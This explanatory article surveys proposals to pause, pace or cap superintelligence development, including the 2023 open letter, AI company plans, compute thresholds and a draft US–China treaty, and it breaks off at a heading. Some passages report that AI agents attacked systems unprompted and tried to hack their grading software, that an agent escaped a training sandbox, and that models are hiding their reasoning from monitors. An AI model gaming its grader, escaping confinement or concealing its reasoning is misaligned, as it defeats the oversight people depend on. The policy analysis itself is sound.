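# Pausing or slowing the development of superintelligence: proposals for international cooperation, the arguments for and against, and whether an agreement could be enforced

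## Superintelligence, frontier development and the ways to restrain it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. No such system exists, though several companies say they are trying to build one. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some AI companies have proposed that developers or governments stop, slow or limit the work that leads towards it, usually by international agreement. This work, called frontier development, consists of training AI models more capable than any that exist and doing the research that leads to them. It does not include selling or using today's models, or most specialised AI, such as software that reads X-rays.

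Superintelligence has no settled definition. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, described it as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity, which is a stricter standard than beating the best individual at each task. A treaty would have to choose between these definitions, since a system might meet the weaker standard well before the stricter one.

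### Training a model and running one

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Later, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and the program adjusts the weights to make right answers more likely. The developer then saves the weights as a file. Running the model, or inference, means loading that file onto chips and computing an answer to a new question without changing the weights.

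Both activities use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Researchers measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. An Nvidia H100, for some years the standard AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take one chip about 40,000 years, or 100,000 chips about five months.

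A developer cannot make up for having few chips by running them for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because chips and methods improve so fast that a shorter run started later would overtake a very long one. The chips also have to be close together, or at least connected by very fast links. Each handles part of the model or part of the data, and they must exchange corrections at every step, so most of them would sit idle if the connections were slow. This is why AI data centres are so large. According to Epoch AI, the largest had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026.

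Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a file of about 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its own chips and used a standard set of 1,319 school mathematics problems to confirm that it worked, but made no claim about speed. NVIDIA's deployment guides call for 16 or 32 chips, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more for a commercial service, according to the hosting company Northflank. Even 64 chips are less than a thousandth of the 100,000 that a large training run may need, though serving millions of customers takes far more than 64 because it requires many copies of the model.

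Most proposals for restraint rest on this gap. To prevent a training run, a government has to watch a limited number of huge sites that use a lot of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Controlling a dangerous model that already exists is much harder, because the government would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that anyone can copy the weights, that ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips, and that no developer can yet prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, but people who oppose a halt have no answer to the copying problem either.

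It is unclear how long the gap will last, because better methods keep cutting the compute that a given level of capability requires. The estimates that Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 in five years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Engineers are also learning to spread one training run over several distant sites, which would let a developer hide it among clusters too small to attract notice.

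Developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so a limit on training alone would not stop them from increasing capability this way. But each copy of the model then requires more compute, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains, so the owner of a given stock of chips can run fewer copies at once. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

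### AI that helps to build its successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training, while researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. AI now does part of both. At Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. If a model helps to build a better one, which is more help with the next, progress could become self-reinforcing. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and the current term is recursive self-improvement.

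Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Others use it more loosely, for AI doing a growing share of the research that produces its more capable successors. The looser sense is more useful for judging an agreement, because AI's share of the research can grow large well before AI does all of it. It also reveals a weakness in any rule that covers only large training runs. A model does AI research through inference, on chips that such a rule doesn't cover, and could keep finding ways to train a dangerous system with less compute even if no one started a forbidden run.

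### Five questions to ask of any proposal

The word "pause" has caused much confusion. In 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI among people who all thought the technology dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that they could not agree on what a pause was. David Manheim, who argued for one, thought afterwards that many opponents had been attacking a policy its supporters did not want. Much of this confusion can be avoided by asking what a proposal restrains, whom it binds, what triggers it, how long it lasts and what ends it.

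The usual candidate for the first of these is the training run, with a threshold in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act already has such a threshold, at 10²⁵ operations, but it serves to identify models that pose "systemic risks" and does not forbid anything, as Epoch AI explains. Officials can check compute before a run begins, but compute is only a proxy for capability and becomes a weaker one as methods improve. That is the argument for restraining research too, and Barnett thinks any restraint of more than a few months would require some limits on research. Checking those limits might involve regular interviews with researchers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. A proposal can also restrict how many chips factories may make, who may buy them and where they may be kept. Or it can limit capability, which comes closest to what people fear, but nobody can reliably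 predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Restraints may bind one company, a group of companies, or whole countries, including everyone in them. In a unilateral pause, a company or country pauses regardless of what its rivals do. A conditional pause starts or continues only if rivals also pause.

A pause could begin on a set date, including today, or in response to an event. Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted a "surgical pause" that would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. This depends on someone being able to recognise that moment. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers base the decision on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if such tests found sufficiently dangerous ones.

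An agreement to pause may lapse after a fixed time, whatever anyone has learned by then, or last until a resumption condition is met. Such a condition must state both what has to be true and who judges whether it is. The "regulatory pause" in the 2023 debate would last until governments had set up an agency to supervise new models, which is at least observable, unlike a condition such as "until AI is safe". A company that is ready to resume and a rival that has fallen behind will read the same evidence differently, and they can't settle the disagreement without an agreed judge. Anthropic likewise says that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who ...".

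### Pause, pacing, capability cap and prohibition

With those questions in hand, the four main forms of restraint can have exact meanings. The examples that follow are invented.

A pause stops frontier development until a set date or until a set condition is met. For example, the United States and China could agree that for twelve months from 1 March, no company in either country will train, or do research towards, a model more capable than the best existing one.

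Pacing limits the speed of capability gains without stopping them. For example, the five largest developers might promise that no new model will use more than twice the training compute of the previous year's largest. This would slow the growth of training compute from its trend of fivefold a year, but it would not limit gains from better methods. If those methods also make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, the promise would reduce the combined gain from fifteenfold a year to sixfold.

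A capability cap is an agreed upper limit on how capable models may become, which the parties may later raise in steps. For example, twenty governments could forbid any model that scores above a certain mark on a joint test of AI research skill, and let a scientific panel raise the mark each time it is satisfied with the safeguards. Developers could go as fast as they like below the mark. How much a cap restricts them depends on how far it is set above today's best model, and a cap set at that model's level would work much like a pause.

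A prohibition is a ban with no end date that the parties lift only if stated conditions are met. For example, a treaty might forbid anyone to build superintelligence until three quarters of its members accept an independent finding that people can control it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a similar ban, to last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety. The text does not specify who would decide when that consensus exists. A prohibition of this sort can resemble a conditional pause on paper, but its parties accept that they may never resume development, whereas the parties to a pause intend to.

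Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same oversight as halting it, because in each case a government must know who is training which systems.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known demand for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue.

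Musk was among those urging the pause (Daily Maverick, *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge*, 2023). The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also named the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

Measured against the five questions, the letter was clear about whom it would bind and when it would start, but vague on the rest. It gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", and it set a minimum of six months but no maximum. The new rules were supposed to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the letter did not make resumption depend on them or appoint anyone to judge. The organisers of the debate later that year could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. *Pause For Thought* called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed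 in support of various stronger or more specific positions. One practical objection was that the companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have stopped very little.

No pause followed, either by agreement or by government order. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after the letter. In February 2025 xAI's Grok-3 became the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by the end of that year a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have carried out 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

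The demand returned in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. By September several company heads had backed a coordinated slowdown and others had rejected it, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was by then stressing that pacing does not mean stopping.

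## What Sutskever and the heads of AI companies have asked for

### Sutskever from 2023 to 2026

Sutskever had suggested limiting the rate of AI progress three years before the July 2026 statement. In May 2023, two months after the open letter, he was OpenAI's chief scientist and wrote a short post with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. In the post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they wanted the leading developers to coordinate. They suggested that either major governments could set up one project for existing efforts to join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The second option is pacing, though they did not use the word. They did not specify a rate or a unit for measuring it.

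They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This international authority would oversee any AI effort above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used what they built. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits.

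The three authors rejected stopping altogether. They argued that the benefits were too large, that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, and that the number of builders was rising. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. This objection is hard to square with their own proposal for an agency that would track compute and energy use around the world. They could answer that the agency would watch only the largest efforts, while a ban has to catch everyone. But if costs keep falling, dangerous efforts will eventually drop below any fixed threshold, and the agency will need as much surveillance as a ban.

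In November 2025 Sutskever, who was by then running a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI did not yet feel powerful because it made so many mistakes. Sutskever predicted that once it did, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety and fierce competitors would work together, as OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do in a small way. Sutskever also said it would be "materially helpful" if the power of the most powerful superintelligence "was somehow capped", but was not sure how to do it, and hoped for "some kind of agreement" to restrain such systems. Sutskever worried that a sufficiently powerful system, pursuing even a sensible goal single-mindedly, might produce results that people would not like.

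This is a very high capability cap. Sutskever was talking about systems that might run on a continent-sized computer cluster, and he expected AI that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years. A cap that high would not have stopped any company, including Safe Superintelligence, from doing what it was doing in 2025.

In his comment on the July 2026 statement, Sutskever wrote that future AI will be far more powerful than anything today, and that dealing with that power will require unprecedented measures "such as the ones described here". These measures are tools for slowing down, which the signatories want governments to help develop before anyone has to use them. He called the problem statement "real", but warned that the plan "works only if it is done internationally" and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Sutskever did not ask for an immediate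 pause in this comment or in the two earlier texts, but all three reflect a belief that the developers have to act together.

### The statement "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, up from 1,134 in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to the signatories, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist.

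Their one request is that the American government back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This wording refers only to AI development that AI itself carries out, so it might not cover a large training run that people designed and supervised. The signatories do not say what should trigger a slowdown, how slow it should be or who would decide.

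These omissions probably explain why people who disagree about whether to slow down, but would all like to be able to, signed. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and senior scientists from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their personal comments show how far apart some of them are. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, looked forward to "the benefits of the coming intelligence explosion", provided that the tools to pace the riskiest capabilities exist "before we need them".

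John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more practical reason for signing. The statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning each company would know that the others also saw a possible need to coordinate, and that the others knew the same about it. A company that privately favours a slowdown has no reason to propose one if it thinks its rivals would laugh. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for coordinating without waiting for the government.

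### Anthropic's offer and Amodei's three steps

Anthropic, one of the market's leaders, had gone further the month before. In a passage of *When AI builds itself* that Lawfare quotes, the company argued that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if there were systems for checking compliance, provided that the other leading developers did so too and could prove it. This offer committed the company to little, because no such systems existed and "we expect that we would" is weaker than a promise.

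In September, Amodei (2026) argued at length for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two things had changed his mind about the need for one. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack into the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

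The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
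3. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Under the pacing Amodei proposed, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He said explicitly that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the risk would fall greatly if pacing gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and the companies spent that time on alignment.

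The second step could break antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law, some of it real and some only perceived, already discourages AI companies from working together on safety. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. The companies therefore cannot carry out much of the plan without the US government, to which the July signatories had also sent their request.

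Amodei hopes for an international agreement but designed his plan so that its first two steps would be worth taking without one, whereas Sutskever thought the effort would work only if it was international.

### The speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model, began using one internally or put one on sale. Testing by government agencies, or by organisations they license, would be mandatory. The government could follow a defined procedure to block any release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

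The speed limit is the most concrete restraint in any of the companies' proposals. Developers have for years used AI models for routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei accepts that, but thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their own successors unaided, and wants the law to draw a line between the two. Under the proposal, a developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The developer's researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

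In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay the rule would cause. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. He generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then push back the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

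Both figures are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The agency could narrow the gap by lengthening the wait, and the power to block dangerous models might narrow it further. Lifland's objection is broader. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows, so it wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

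Amodei rejects that course. The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though it says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with the company's June report, in which it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did. The two are consistent only if Amodei counts a short pause that everyone observes as a form of pacing.

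### OpenAI's safety bars and its limit on superintelligence

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning a few days before Amodei's first essay. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) is mostly about the difficulty of knowing what a model will do. OpenAI's main approach has been to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer. The company does not train the model on how that reasoning looks, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in it. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and becoming much smarter without writing anything out.

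Pachocki concluded that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". Developers would then have to meet those bars to continue development, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce this requirement. This is closer to a condition for resuming development than anything Amodei wrote in September, although Pachocki did not say what a model would have to do to meet the bars.

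Yet the first of three goals that Pachocki and Altman had outlined for OpenAI shortly before the essay is to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. The essay says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki adds that he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. In his view, the strongest argument for speed is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI.

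In late November, Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, on the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. They want the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

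OpenAI is now asking for a capability cap that rises in steps, much like the one Sutskever had wished for a year earlier but did not know how to build. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. When they wrote with Sutskever in 2023, they did describe an inspectorate.

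They do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which gives some idea of how high it would be. If OpenAI means this seriously, Pachocki's account of monitoring suggests a limit not very far above the company's present models. But the phrase "human abilities" could allow a higher one. If it includes what people can do with the help of AI, each better model would be a reason to raise the limit, and the limit might never restrict development.

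### The five questions applied

The table sets the proposals against the five questions from the previous section.

| Proposal | What it restrains | Whom it binds | Trigger | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Yearly growth in capability | Leading developers, under an international authority | None given for the speed limit; a threshold for inspections | Open-ended | Not stated |
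| Sutskever on the Dwarkesh Podcast, November 2025 | Power of the most powerful systems | Not stated | Extreme capability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development | Anthropic and rivals at or near the frontier | Rivals verifiably slow down or pause | Temporary | Left to the terms of an agreement |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it seeks tools for pacing | Nobody | None | None | None |
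| Pachocki, September 2026 | Scaling of more capable models | Companies that volunteer, then all | Too little confidence in alignment and monitoring | Until shared safety bars exist | Meeting the bars |
| Amodei, November 2026 (speed limit only) | Use of a new model to build better ones | Frontier companies under American law | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days at first | End of the wait, which an agency may extend |
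| OpenAI, November 2026 | Capability relative to people | All frontier laboratories | Reaching a threshold | As long as safeguards fall short | Showing enough safeguards |

Only Anthropic's June offer includes a pause in all frontier development. The other proposals would let development continue, either more slowly or up to a ceiling.

The proposals are weakest in the last column. Pachocki's proposal and Altman and Brockman's set the firmest conditions for going ahead, but both depend on a judgement about safety, and neither settles who would make it. Pachocki lists several kinds of body that could enforce the bars but does not choose between them. Amodei's 60-day waiting period largely avoids this problem because it ends without anyone having to judge whether the model is safe. It therefore guarantees very little, since the 60 days can pass without anyone learning that the model is safe.

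### The charge of self-interest

All of these proposals come from people with a lot of money at stake, as critics noticed early. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June report days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by saying how dangerously good it is. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that a policy essay Amodei published that month also dwelt on Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and so presented investors with the company's head start in complying with them. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* claims in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

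The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Amodei was publishing research on AI risk in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. A selfish motive is also weak evidence of why someone supports a slowdown, because one can be found for anyone who does. A company in the lead would like to stay there, and a company behind would like time to catch up. Altman and Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

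The details of what the companies ask for are better evidence of whether they want regulation as a shield. A firm with that aim would normally seek one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects anyone who complies from being sued. Amodei rejects both in passages of his November essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and compliance should not protect a company from liability. He would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. But audits and risk assessments take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's, so the rules could still favour the incumbents.

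In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more serious criticism, which does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf does not think such a company can police itself. In an accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was very concerned and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also challenged Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, while the evaluators have no such power behind them.

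Amodei's November proposals would address some of this by legally requiring the evaluators and giving the government power to stop a dangerous model, but Congress would have to pass them first. Until then, the companies' conduct is the best evidence of what they mean.

OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was training. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed by the November post, suggesting that the head of one of the biggest AI laboratories is well placed to do something about the speed of AI. OpenAI answers that without shared rules, a cautious laboratory falls behind.

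Anthropic sold its shares as planned and began working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not reacting to an incident. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes doesn't.

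Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because the delay can cost Anthropic a good deal and still slow AI very little. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may well lose customers to a rival, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, and the run will use whatever they find.

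The waiting period would have a larger effect, by Lifland's estimates, but Anthropic has been more tentative about it. It has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Lifland estimates that keeping to 14 days throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the company's automation of AI research by about two weeks and of most white-collar work by about four. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the restraints to cost them much.

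## Proposed international agreements on superintelligence

The companies mostly did not say who would decide when development could resume. Campaigners, researchers and strategists outside the companies have tried to be more specific, and one group has drafted treaty articles that limit how many unregistered chips anyone may keep.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In the shortest proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of people signed the statement. The signatories included Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon,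 once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

The ban stays in force if either condition is unmet. A system that every expert thought safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it, and public support would not be enough if the experts were split. Experts were split in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. The statement does not specify what percentage of experts would make a consensus or which countries' publics must agree. The American public might be willing years before the Chinese public, or vice versa.

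A bigger practical problem is that the statement forbids only the last step, building superintelligence. A workable ban has to start earlier, because otherwise a company could lawfully train one stronger model after another until one turned out to be superintelligent.

### A draft treaty to carry out a ban

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty in November 2025 to show how governments could put such a ban into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett is one of them. Members would promise not to build superintelligence and not to permit work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. It therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI without permission and beyond its limits is trying to build superintelligence. The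 limits themselves are numbers:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Forbidden |

The ban would cover training runs much smaller than today's largest. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took 500 times as many operations as the draft would allow, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many of their weights are public and no government could recall them. But developers could not improve them much, and any new general-purpose model would have to be trained with far less compute than the best models already on sale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale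 of training is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Officials could approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

The rules on chips follow from these limits. Within 120 days, members would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Using fast, low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model but would take impractically long to train a forbidden one. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely.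 Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and the treaty's governing council could cap yearly production, to prevent any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and then developing superintelligence quickly.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, although they concede that this is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the slowest of the rates that Barnett cites. Even at that rate, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10²⁴ operations in less than six years, and the limit would no longer prevent anyone from building models as capable as today's. A single discovery can also reduce the required compute without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. The draft therefore forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or makes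 the treaty harder to verify, and lets developers use only methods from an approved list in medium-sized training runs. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, and would at first be its only members. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto decisions by its technical staff. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. The technical body can therefore react quickly to a new discovery, but either government can undo that reaction within a month. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China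 claims as its own territory, could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear sites.

Since no government is ready to sign the full agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments adopt it in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make AI work more transparent. The search for chips could also proceed in stages, with governments declaring sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. They acknowledge that a slower schedule gives a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

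Members would first refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would move from diplomacy and sanctions to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft's main text does not specify how far they may go. A footnote compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass nuclear exchange and says members must treat it accordingly, which seems to leave room for military force.

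The treaty has no end date and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. Development would then continue in a project that the whole world monitors. They leave the exact terms open and do not list public support, the second condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. The draft is clearer than the companies' proposals about who decides, because the council's rules would let either the United States or China keep the ban in force alone, but it does not require the two governments to base their decisions on the evidence.

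Part of the treaty's design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before anyone had trained a model that could automate much of AI research. They warn that once such a model exists, governments will also have to control inference, which requires more invasive measures. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so that point is much nearer than when they wrote, and a treaty that covers only training would do less than they intended.

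### Plan A

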